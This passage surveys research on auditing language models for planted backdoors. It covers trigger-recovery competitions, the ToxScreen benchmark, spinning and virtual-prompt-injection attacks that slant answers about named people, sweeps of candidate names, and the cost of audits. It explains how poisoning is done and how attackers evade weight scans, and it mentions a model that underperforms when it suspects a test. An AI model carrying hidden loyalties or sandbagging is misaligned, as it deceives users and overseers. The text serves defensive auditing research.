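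In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won the smaller-model track, explained much of why optimisation misses the planted trigger. They started GCG at planted triggers they already had and checked whether it moved. It did not move for about 33% of the triggers in the final model and 5.5% in the practice model. For the rest, swapping a token or two made the payload more probable. A search that moves away from the planted trigger is unlikely to settle on it when started elsewhere.

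The organisers had trained the final model to resist such searches, which is probably why more of its triggers remained unchanged. The training also made the payloads harder to elicit from a random start. An attacker who installs a backdoor this carefully leaves fewer accidental triggers, so a search succeeds less often, but any string it finds is more likely to be the planted trigger.

Straznickas and colleagues also found that when they searched for one payload's trigger, starting from the known trigger for an unrelated payload, GCG sometimes succeeded within three steps. They could not explain this result, but it suggests that planted triggers may share something that random text lacks, and the team named it as the place to resume the work. An auditor would need to know at least one trigger already to use this approach.

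In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) calls trigger reconstruction an ill-conditioned inverse problem, meaning that the effect constrains the cause too weakly to identify it. He also guesses that the gap between producing the payload and recovering the trigger widens as models grow. The contest can't confirm this because recall was already no better than guessing and REASR was close to its maximum, so the gap had almost no room to grow.

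### The jailbreak backdoors of 2024

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) ran a contest with a broader payload, described in *Competition Report*. They gave each of five copies of a seven-billion-parameter chatbot a secret string that made the model comply with any harmful request ending in it. Teams had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate model scored the answers, giving more harmful ones lower scores.

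One of the planted strings was "CalatheaOrnata", the Latin name of a houseplant, and it lowered that model's average score from 2.7 to −12.0. Eight teams found strings that scored between −3.8 and −7.0, such as "GributesEfficientPhonograph", and none of them resembles the plant's name. One of the eight strings was "handsome" followed by what looks like a person's name. The team had submitted it for all five models, apparently without any search, and the other four models' scores stayed positive. An auditor looking for a name could easily have concluded that this person's name was the houseplant model's planted trigger.

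The planted string had by far the strongest effect in that model, but nobody found it. In another model, the planted string was "ILoveAppleJuice", which scored −5.2. The contestant Kryštof Mitka recovered it exactly, but two other teams beat his score with nonsense strings that scored −7.1 and −6.0. The better of the two shared no token with the planted string. An auditor who ranked these three strings by effect would have put the planted one last.

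Mitka succeeded by comparing the five models, which were copies of the same base model with different triggers. Training changes the embeddings of a trigger's tokens more than those of other tokens, so he looked for tokens whose embeddings in one copy differed most from those in the other four. For the model whose trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. He guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English, and missed only the exclamation mark.

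The winning team used the same idea to narrow its search. It kept only tokens that had changed a lot in every comparison, which left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion possible five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. The houseplant model had 480 candidates left, which allow about 25 trillion strings, and no team found its trigger.

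This is fairly encouraging for triggers that are names, because a person who saw the fragments "Brand" and "vik" could do what Mitka did. But Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several sibling models with different backdoors. They also poisoned a quarter of the training data, though 5% is enough for this attack, and lighter poisoning may well change the embeddings less.

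### Later attempts to single out the planted string

Later experiments confirm that substitute triggers are common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in models with several kinds of backdoor. Moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. *ContextBench* (2025) tested prompt optimisation on models that a password unlocks. The search recovered one-token passwords but failed on longer ones. It also failed on a model that deliberately underperformed whenever the prompt suggested a test. Many different openings could trigger that behaviour, much as many phrases can refer to one governor, but the search found none that a judge model accepted as similar to the real ones.

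The searches that have recovered exact triggers relied on more than the payload. Li and colleagues penalised words that legitimately favour the label, and their triggers were at most a few tokens long. Khilar, like Mitka, had other models for comparison, though Khilar's were clean. Khilar's method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and ranks tokens by how strongly the difference acts on them in the early layers. This ranking is nearly useless by itself, because any two fine-tunes of the same base model change many of the same things. The token scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in several clean fine-tunes.

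With that correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the planted phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in models of under half a billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the identification problem comes from searching for strings by their effect, and that the weights can hold information about which trigger the attacker chose. But an attacker can suppress that information. When Khilar added the method's formula to the training objective as a penalty, the backdoor worked as well as before and the method failed to recover either of the two triggers. The triggers still ranked first in some layers, but the method reports only the best score across all layers.

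Khilar also doubts that exact recovery is always a well-defined goal, because training on one trigger probably makes close variants of it work too. When the trigger is a name, a variant that identifies the same person is just as useful to the auditor, for example "Gov. Brandvik" when the attacker trained on "Teodora Brandvik". But a variant can also be someone else's name. In ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, the names of two other presidents set off a backdoor keyed to Joe Biden.

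### ToxScreen

ToxScreen is the largest test so far of whether an auditor with realistic resources can recover a trigger. Hughes and colleagues released about 800 backdoored models in July 2026, built from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. There are four payloads:

- complying with harmful requests,
- labelling harmful messages as safe,
- answering in a very negative tone,
- attacking one named individual, whose presence in the conversation is itself the trigger.

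For the other three payloads, the triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", varied references to Biden, and a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples. To check their results, they also trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. The imagined auditor doesn't have these controls, only the suspect model's weights and knowledge of the payload.

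Hughes and colleagues defend that last assumption in a post about the benchmark. They argue that a normal model already has many conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when given "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any input that changes the model's behaviour would find too many harmless examples. This is a good argument for fixing the type of payload, but it is weaker for entity keys, where the type might be "unfair to somebody" without specifying who.

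The searches used GCG with a five-token suffix and the target text "Sure, here is", a typical start to a compliant answer. Some versions also used the model's internal activity. Models tend to represent refusal as a direction in that activity, and these versions rewarded suffixes that moved the activity away from it. This made the suffixes better at producing harmful answers. All the searches returned generic jailbreaks, and none recovered a planted trigger.

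Optimisation returns these strings largely because its objective counts anything that makes the model output "Sure, here is" as a success, and jailbreaks do that without any backdoor. The triggers were often easy to find by other means, since a plain test of candidate tokens ranked "pls" first in many of the same models. Some backdoors were too weak for any search to be expected to find them. For example, even the strongest version of the negative-tone payload in the 7B and 70B models worked less than 10% of the time.

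Better tuning of GCG might produce more working suffixes, but the 2023 challenge suggests it would not help recover planted triggers. The winners adjusted GCG's settings and cut the time to force a chosen output from 120 seconds to 17, but they still identified none of the planted triggers.

### What a working substitute is good for

Whether it matters that the string is not the planted name depends on what the auditor has to decide. A company choosing between models can reject one that produces something alarming, whichever string caused it. Repairing a model may not require the exact trigger either, since Zhang and colleagues weakened backdoors in classifiers by retraining on triggers that a language model had guessed.

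Jailbreakers use optimisers to force chosen phrases out of models that nobody has tampered with, so a working string is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems. Hughes and colleagues treat a string with a high attack success rate (ASR) as evidence that the behaviour can be elicited, but not as proof that somebody planted it. To show that it was planted, the auditor would have to show that the same search works much less well on a clean control model.

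A string that works can be seriously misleading when the suspected payload is favouritism. An auditor might give GCG the target "Governor Brandvik is an outstanding leader" and get a string that produces it. The same search would probably succeed for the governor of every other state, so the result is not evidence of a backdoor favouring Brandvik. The auditor could compare how long each search took, since a planted link might make praise for one governor unusually easy to force. But a backdoor that makes the model favour a governor in answers about roads and schools, using different words, need not make that one sentence any easier to produce.

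When a model has a secret loyalty, an auditor mostly wants to learn whom it serves, but a substitute gives no sign of this. The auditor therefore can't tell which past answers need checking or where to start looking for the culprit. A substitute that happens to contain a name, like the "handsome" string in the 2024 contest, may even point to an innocent person.

### Signs of tampering that name nobody

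Some evidence of tampering doesn't involve a trigger. Several of ToxScreen's backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak. In an 8B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusal, adding a random token to a harmful request produced compliance about half the time. But this sign is unreliable. Among the strongest refusal backdoors, the 12B model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, while the 7B model complied with 1% and the 70B model with none, although their backdoors still worked, with attack success rates of 64% and 40%. There is also little reason to expect this sign in a model whose backdoor only makes it flatter a governor.

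Backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Compared with the clean controls, scores moved by between −7.5 and +10 points, while scores on three other standard tests barely changed on average. Backdoors against refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made answers negative, including those that targeted one person, raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor for such shifts. However, they measured each shift against a matched clean model, which their own auditor lacks. Without one, the auditor could not tell that a TruthfulQA score was ten points higher than it should be.

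Other scans look only at the weights, without running the model. Many people customise a model by downloading and adding a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes, and an attacker can put a backdoor in that file. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tested a scan on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a 3B model. The scan breaks each adapter's changes into independent directions and checks, among other things, whether a few directions account for most of the change. It was 97% accurate, with under 2% false positives.

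That false-positive rate would still be a problem for a site that hosts adapters. If one adapter in a thousand were poisoned, a scan of 100,000 could raise up to about 2,000 false alarms while looking for 100 poisoned files. Each alarm would show only that the adapter looks odd, so someone would have to find out what it does and to whom. Scans of this kind may also work less well on bigger models. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

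Innocent differences in training can also look like tampering. A simpler version of Khilar's method works as a detector, raising an alarm if any token's score is above the range for clean models. At first it flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that run.

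The strength of the backdoor also matters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on the US programme behind the competition that BAIT entered, tested the best detectors on two groups of language models. Detection was often perfect on models where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, but some detectors did much worse on 12 models with less reliable triggers. An attacker who wants a governor to get slightly kinder answers doesn't need a trigger that works 95% of the time, and such a weak bias would probably be harder to detect than the backdoors in any of those 12 models.

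## Can a scanner simply test every name?

Gradient searches choose among all possible strings, which is why they so often find a jailbreak rather than the trigger. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a name can run a candidate sweep instead. The auditor puts each name from a list into the same set of prompts and checks which one changes the answers most. A sweep can't return a gibberish suffix, and it needs only the model's outputs. But the list has to include the right name, and that name has to have some effect in the prompts that the auditor chose.

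### Slanting text about a chosen name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built the kind of backdoor that a sweep of names should catch. Their models summarise news articles normally, but give a favourable summary of any article that mentions a chosen name. They call this spinning. A spun summary still has to be a reasonable summary of the article. When a story about an escaped lion contained the trigger word, one of their models wrote that "a badass lion" had escaped, while the unmodified model wrote "a three-year-old lion".

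Ordinary data poisoning is awkward for this attack because it would take thousands of glowing summaries of articles about, say, a new politician, and the attacker doesn't yet have a model that writes them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead attached an existing sentiment classifier to the summariser's output and trained the summariser until the classifier labelled its summaries positive. Picking a single word at each position would have blocked the gradient between the two models, so they gave the classifier an average of its word embeddings, weighted by the probability that the summariser assigned to each word. Some of the trigger-inversion methods that defenders use search over mixtures of words in the same way.

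To get articles about the chosen name, they took BBC stories, found a name that appeared in both the story and its reference summary, and replaced it with the trigger. If *x* is an article without the trigger and *x\** the same article with it, training minimises

$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pos}}(x^*)+\frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x^*)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{neg}}(x)\Big)$$

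*L*_sum is large when the summary is far from the reference summary. *L*_pos is large when the classifier doesn't label the summary positive, and *L*_neg is large when it doesn't label it negative. The last term stops the model from making every summary positive. The weight α balances accuracy against slant, and *c* reduces the influence of the two terms in brackets.

The classifier labelled 41.2% of the unmodified summariser's summaries positive. The table gives the corresponding percentages for spun models when the article contained the trigger.

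| Trigger | Frequency in the news articles | Positive summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Very common | 69.5% |
| Prime Minister | Very common | 51.9% |
| Mozilla | Rare | 70.7% |
| David Attenborough | Rare | 49.6% |
| Marsha Mellow | Invented | 69.1% |

How famous the name was made little difference. Across 15 triggers the rise was between 8 and 30 points, and the three invented names were all in the upper part of that range. An attacker can therefore choose almost any name as the trigger, including one that was not in the model's training data. Summary quality fell by at most 2.4 points on a standard score of about 42, so an owner who checked only quality would probably not notice.

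### A sweep of forty companies

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a defence, which uses only the model's outputs:

1. Take a set of test articles and a list of candidate names.
2. For each candidate, put the name into every article. Run the model on the original and the altered version.
3. Convert both summaries into vectors with a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measure the distance between them.
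4. Average the distance over all the articles. This average, *d*, is the candidate's score.
5. Flag a candidate if its score is far above the median *M* of all the scores:

$$\frac{d-M}{1.4826\times \text{MAD}}>2.24$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. Neural Cleanse uses nearly the same outlier test to find a suspiciously small image overlay.

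The test used three spun models with different kinds of slant, all with Twitter as the trigger. The sweep covered 40 Fortune 500 companies whose names are single tokens. It flagged all three models and identified Twitter as the trigger.

Unlike trigger inversion, this procedure needs no target text or list of labels, because any slant, such as praise or insults, can affect the distance between two summaries. In the Brandvik model, an auditor would only need to see that inserting Brandvik's name changes the answers more than inserting other governors' names does.

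Testing forty names that include the right one is easy, though, and Twitter was a strong trigger. The threshold of 2.24 also suits a short list. If the scores of harmless names follow a normal curve, about one in 80 will exceed it by chance, which would mean more than 12,000 false alarms in a list of a million.

An attacker could try to evade the sweep by training the model to write similar summaries with and without the trigger. The third term of the loss already does this, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a heavy weight on it removes the slant. With α = 0.99 and *c* = 1, 40.8% of summaries were positive with the trigger and 40.9% without. At *c* = 8, about four points of slant remained, which might be enough for an attacker who influences millions of summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not report how well the sweep detects a slant this weak.

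### Testing tokens in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger sweep for the token look-up in their ToxScreen benchmark, but they tested tokens instead of names. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR).

They did this for 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17. The method did best where the backdoor was strong. The trigger ranked first in an 8B model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, where it worked on 97% of prompts, and in a 7B model, where it worked on 87%.

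This measures how well ASR ranks a trigger already in the pool, not whether a scanner can discover one, since Hughes and colleagues put the trigger there themselves. For a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would include a given token such as "pls" only 16% of the time. An auditor could test all 150,000 with about six times as much computation, but that still wouldn't cover a phrase such as "the year is 2027". Hughes and colleagues also inserted each candidate at the start or end of the prompt, depending on where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

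The ranking is also less informative when many other candidates have a high attack success rate (ASR). In the easily jailbroken 8B refusal model, unplanted tokens had a median ASR of 53%. In a 4B model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking is uninformative. In another 4B model, where the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

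Testing names for favouritism should have less of this problem, because few random words make a model attack a particular person, whereas many make a fragile model drop its refusals. In ToxScreen's entity-steering models, which speak badly of Elon Musk, the payload appeared in 55 to 100% of answers that discussed him, depending on the model, and in 0 to 3% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

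Hughes and colleagues call this attack invisible to token-level search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A list of names partly solves this problem, because the auditor can treat everyone on it as a possible target. The auditor would ask the same questions about each person and have a second model score the answers for hostility towards that person. Musk would probably stand out, although some people attract criticism in any model. Hughes and colleagues did not test this, because their pool consisted of random tokens.

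### Separating a planted trigger from a jailbreak

When several candidates have a high ASR, the auditor needs another way to tell the planted trigger from the rest. Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on the model's curvature, meaning how its sensitivity to small changes varies.

The test starts with a number *B* that measures how strongly the model is refusing, which is how far its internal activity on a given prompt points in the refusal direction. The gradient of *B* with respect to the weights θ shows which weights the refusal depends on. The test then asks how much that gradient shifts when the input *x* changes slightly:

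$$\mathbf{M}=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\|\mathbf{M}\|_{\text{op}}$$

**M** is a huge matrix with a row for every weight and a column for every input dimension. Its operator norm, σ₁, is the largest factor by which **M** can stretch a small change in the input. A computer can estimate σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by **M**, without building the full matrix.

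On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues' hypothesis is that a planted trigger routes the computation around the weights that carry out refusal, so σ₁ collapses, while an ordinary jailbreak lowers *B* but leaves the connection largely intact. For each candidate *c* they therefore compute a suppression ratio:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

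The ratio divides the value for the prompt with the candidate added by the value for the prompt alone. A low ratio suggests a planted trigger. Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The reported cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results, so an auditor would have to calibrate it.

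In their accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The gradient searches never recovered it, but a plain ranking by ASR put it first in half the cells. The curvature test seems most useful as a second check on a sweep's shortlist.

The test may be less useful for a backdoor that makes a model flatter a governor. Refusal is a well-studied behaviour with a known direction. The auditor would need a similar direction for favourable treatment, and Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor's internal representation often doesn't match that of the behaviour it produces. The test also separates planted triggers from jailbreaks, whereas a sweep of names has to separate them from the names of popular people, and nobody has shown that σ₁ stays high for those names.

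### When a related name works too

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's sweep also gave Facebook a high anomaly score, although the trigger was Twitter. They attribute this to the similarity between the two names. An auditor with two flagged companies can investigate both, but in ToxScreen the backdoor spread much further.

Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into one of their 8B models using varied references to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not in the poisoned data, also triggered it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The curvature test didn't distinguish the names either, as all of them cut σ₁ to between 14% and 22% of its normal value. The model had apparently learned a category, something like "prominent US politician". A perfect sweep of this model would identify the category, but the auditor would still have to guess which member the attacker had in mind.

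The result also depends on which names are tested. If the auditor had tested only recent US presidents, all of them would have scored about the same and an outlier test would have flagged none of them. The list needs actors, companies and foreign politicians as well, so that the presidents stand out as a group.

How far a backdoor spreads to other names depends partly on how the attacker trained the model. Most of Lamerton and Roger's models had learned to refuse when the conversation was about the wrong politician. These models stayed loyal to one politician, with at most one activation in 100 conversations about eight others. An otherwise similar model trained without such counterexamples activated in 19 of 100, mostly for politicians similar to the target, though Lamerton and Roger think the true figure is nearer 13 because their judge over-counted.

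A backdoor that leaks from its trigger name to others in the same category is easier to detect but harder to trace to a person. If the category is presidents, for example, testing a few of them is enough to detect it. An auditor could therefore test a few names from each category, then every name in any category that reacts. This shortcut would fail if the attacker had used counterexamples to restrict the trigger to one name. The auditor would then have to test that exact name, but finding it would be strong evidence of whom the attacker chose.

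Similarity in meaning doesn't always determine which neighbours of a trigger also activate the backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, put backdoors in LoRA adapters that make a 1.5B model classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system's instructions). The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. When the trigger was placed before a malicious prompt, the model labelled the prompt "benign".

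Lelle found that the model had learned to respond to the token "RFC". Lelle had expected it to learn the general form of a citation to a technical standard. After training on 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations set off the backdoor 96% of the time if they had a section number and 90% of the time if they didn't. Citations of other standards bodies in the same format did so only 17% of the time. With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor spread less. The exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%.

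The same trigger had a different effect on a 1B Llama model, which is from another family. Almost any opening that began with lowercase "per" set off the backdoor. With the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which has no single rare word like "RFC", the first model learned the phrase as a whole. Replacing "authorized" with "approved" barely mattered, but putting the phrase in capitals cut the success rate in one adapter from 82% to 42%, and no unrelated phrase set off the backdoor.

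The difference between Lelle's results and the Biden result probably comes largely from the poisoned data. A fixed phrase lets the model rely on one distinctive token, while varied references to one man have little in common except their meaning. If this carries over to people, a backdoor trained only on the string "Governor Brandvik" might respond to "Governor" with any surname, or to anyone called Brandvik. One trained on her titles and nicknames might respond to other governors. A sweep would show either pattern, but the auditor would have to test variations of the name to interpret the result.

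Lelle also tested the detector with the trigger left off the list. The detector tries 21 phrases and looks for a large gap between the most effective phrase and the average, or for a high average. With five other RFC citations still on the list, it separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones. When Lelle removed those citations too, the gap identified 25 of the 30. For the "system override" trigger, with no related phrase on the list, the gap did not distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones. It was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three poisoned ones.

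Weight-based methods can also return neighbours. Khilar tested attackers who left a model's early layers untrained to avoid the scan. For the trigger "Pelican dossier", the method returned "hawk" or "folder", each similar to one of the trigger's words. If the trigger were a person's name, the method could return somebody else's name.

### What a million names would cost

If an auditor has a list of a million people and organisations, testing each name on 150 prompts, as in ToxScreen, takes 150 million completions. This is large but not absurd, since ToxScreen's 28 cells, with 24,000 candidates each and 150 prompts per candidate, come to about 100 million. If an answer averages 100 tokens and a GPU running a small model produces 5,000 tokens a second, the sweep takes about 35 days on one GPU. With a larger model at $10 per million tokens, it would cost about $150,000.

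Using a model as a judge adds to the cost of scanning. Hughes and colleagues scored their sweep with a small open model because calling Claude Haiku 4.5 for each of 24,000 candidates would have been too expensive.

An auditor can save money by screening every name on 5 prompts and then retesting the top 1% on 150. The first pass takes 5 million completions and the second takes 1.5 million, for a total of 6.5 million. A trigger that works nearly every time will easily reach the second pass, but one that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of producing no hit in the first.

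| First pass | Total completions | Chance that a 10% trigger gets no hit in the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts per name | 6.5 million | 59% |
| 20 prompts per name | 21.5 million | 12% |
| 30 prompts per name | 31.5 million | 4% |

A single hit may not be enough to reach the second pass, either. Suppose the payload also appears in 1% of answers about ordinary names, in line with the untriggered rates for ToxScreen's sentiment and entity backdoors. In a first pass of 5 prompts, about 49,000 of the million names would get at least one hit by chance, but the second pass has only 10,000 places. With ties broken at random, a trigger that works 10% of the time would reach the second pass only about 14% of the time. With 20 prompts, it would do so a little under half the time.

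Triggers this weak are realistic. When Lamerton and Roger audited one of their models using its activation condition, the right politician's name produced the loyal behaviour in 18% of completions, compared with 4 to 8% for four other politicians. A slant is even harder to detect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that further training a spun summariser on clean articles reduced the slant to 3.6 points. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference that small for one name takes about 3,000 summaries with the name and 3,000 without it.

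The prompts must also let the payload change the answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that spinning has no effect on a summary that was already positive, and that some stories are too grim for any honest summary to be cheerful. Questions with a range of defensible answers, such as whether the governor's toll-road sale was a good deal, are therefore better test prompts than biographical questions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that the effect depended on where the trigger appeared in the article. If the backdoor also has an activation condition, the auditor must repeat the tests under each circumstance they want to check, which Lamerton and Roger consider computationally prohibitive even for a fairly modest search.

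An auditor who has the weights may be able to use Khilar's token ranking to test only the names that contain high-ranking tokens. To prepare the ranking, the auditor runs the trusted base model on every token. This takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on that base.

This could still work against an attacker who trains the model to suppress the method's score. In Khilar's test of that attack, one trigger still ranked between 2nd and 8th in the vocabulary and the other between 161st and 863rd, so both stayed in the top 1,000 tokens. If those 1,000 tokens appeared evenly across names of four tokens each, about 8% of the million names would contain at least one. Testing those names on 150 prompts each would take about 12 million completions, less than a tenth as many as the full sweep, and would avoid the weak first pass.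 But this evidence comes from only two triggers in very small models. Another attacker defeated the method completely by planting the backdoor in layers above those the method reads and filling the lower layers with noise.

### Names that no list contains

A list of a million entries may cover fewer than a million people, because one person can take up several entries. For Musk, Hughes and colleagues' data include "Musk", "Elon", "the Tesla CEO", "the SpaceX founder" and "the X owner". Testing five or ten forms for everyone would take five or ten times as much compute. Often this would be unnecessary. The Biden backdoor responded to "Joe Biden" although that exact form was missing from its training data, so testing the most common form of each name would have caught it. But an attacker could train the model to respond to "Teodora Brandvik" and behave normally on "Governor Brandvik", so the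 auditor would need to test the right form as well as the right person.

Covering other languages multiplies the list again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also spun translation models, with a different trigger for each source language: "CCCP" (the Soviet Union's initials in Russian) and "UdSSR" (the German equivalent). The share of translations with the chosen sentiment rose by 14 points for Russian and 22 for German. An English list would contain neither string. A backdoor that responds to a name's meaning might also respond to its translation, but these experiments did not test that, so the auditor can't assume it.

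A sweep can also return a name that belongs to many people. One of the spinning triggers was "Michael", and a scan that found it would have recovered the exact trigger without identifying a particular person.

Obscure targets are a bigger gap, because lists of notable names leave out most journalists, local officials, activists and small businesses, any of whom an attacker may want to discredit. The three invented names show that a backdoor can target someone the model has no information about. Even if a complete list existed, testing all eight billion people alive on 5 prompts each would take 40 billion completions. The auditor could instead test a much shorter list of separate first names and surnames. That would work if the backdoor responds to part of a name, as it does in some models, but an attacker could use counterexamples to train the model not to do so, as Lamerton and Roger did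 for other politicians.

Some names don't exist yet when the auditor runs the sweep. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose a method that needs no existing texts about the trigger because an attacker may want to promote a new product or an emerging politician. Someone planning to found a company next year could put its name into a model today, and no outsider would have a reason to test it. The auditor can repeat the sweep as new names appear, which takes little compute, since testing a thousand new names on 150 prompts requires only 150,000 completions. But by then people may have been using the model for months.

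## What if the key is a subject, an affiliation or a situation?

Even a complete list of names would miss some backdoors, because the auditor also has to put each name into prompts where it can affect the answer. For example, an auditor might add "Teodora Brandvik" to the end of "How long should I boil an egg?" A model that flatters Governor Brandvik whenever someone discusses her will probably just answer the question about the egg, because that answer contains no opinion of her for the backdoor to change.

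How much this matters depends on the payload. Mentioning a client in Tibet could make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure because every answer contained code in which the payload could appear. Adding "Joe Biden" to a harmful request can also set off a backdoor that suppresses refusals, since the payload is compliance with that request. Adding a name to an unrelated prompt is much less likely to work when the payload is an opinion about the person named. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's sweep of company names avoided this problem by putting each name into a news story that the model had to summarise.

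### Topics as triggers

An early version of this backdoor for chatbots is Virtual Prompt Injection, which Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The user never types the virtual prompt, but the model answers as if they had:

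$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t\\[2pt] \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *M* is the backdoored model, *x* is the user's instruction, *p* is the virtual prompt and ⊕ joins two texts. 𝒳ₜ is the set of instructions that fit the scenario. Nobody could list them all, so the attacker defines the set by a description.

To plant the backdoor, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied instructions about the topic. They added the virtual prompt to each one, collected a stronger model's answers, and then deleted the virtual prompt, which left ordinary instructions paired with slanted answers. These pairs made up 1% of the training data for Alpaca, a chatbot with seven billion parameters. They then tested the model on 200 new instructions about each topic and 200 about each of nine related topics.

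| Planted topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, backdoored model | Most similar other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | Kamala Harris, 0% to 1.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | DeepMind, 6.2% to 11.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | Euthanasia, 7.3% to 10.2% |

The slant spread little beyond its target. Answers about Donald Trump were 35.5% negative before and 36% after, whereas Trump's name also triggered the Biden backdoor in ToxScreen. The two experiments used different payloads, training data and models, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the contrasting results.

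An auditor who suspected one of these topics could confirm the slant with a few questions. An auditor with no particular topic in mind could ask about many and rank them by how negative the answers are, but that ranking can mislead. In the abortion model, 54.6% of answers about censorship were negative, so censorship would rank far above abortion. The clean model's rate for censorship was almost as high, at 52.2%.

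Favourable slants are harder to spot because models' answers about most people are already positive. The clean model's answers about Biden were 82.5% positive, and a backdoor meant to promote him raised that to 93%. By the usual rule of thumb, an auditor comparing the suspect model with a clean one would need about 160 answers from each to detect that rise reliably, but only about 14 from each to detect the negative slant. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, which reports more than 1,000 experiments, also found positive bias difficult to induce with either semantic triggers or fixed strings. Semantic triggers were generally better at inducing negative bias. Smearing the governor's rival is therefore easier than flattering the governor, and it leaves a larger effect for a scan to find.

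A trigger scenario can also be a kind of task. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, the scenario was writing Python code and the payload was a harmless extra line that prints a message. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and 3% of Java answers. A list of names would not include this trigger. They tested two defences, filtering the training data and asking the model to avoid bias, and neither searches for the trigger.

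### A model that turns hostile when Musk comes up

Hughes and colleagues used a stronger version of the topic trigger in ToxScreen, their benchmark, for the entity-steering models that speak badly of Elon Musk. They gave Claude his name, aliases such as "the Tesla CEO" and some biographical facts, and had it write eight kinds of prompt, including direct questions, comparisons, requests for recommendations and tangential questions. The poisoned data paired 592 of these prompts with hostile answers. Another 500 examples paired similar prompts about other subjects with neutral answers.

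These are the results for the strongest such backdoor at each model size:

| Model size (parameters) | Hostile, when the answer discusses Musk | Hostile, on prompts that don't mention him |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 95% | 0% |
| 4B | 63% | 0% |
| 7B | 92% | 3% |
| 8B | 97% | 0% |
| 12B | 55% | 0% |
| 70B | 100% | 0% |

The 7B and 70B models had barely learned ToxScreen's general negative-tone payload, with attack success rates of 5% and 8%. Hostility towards Musk was apparently easier to teach them. But all 60 test prompts named Musk, so the table doesn't show how often the payload appears when a user asks only about Tesla's factories.

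GCG has no fixed text to search for here, and a sweep that adds random tokens to unrelated prompts will rarely start a conversation about Musk. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, their post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues expect token look-ups to fail on any trigger that isn't one or a few tokens long.

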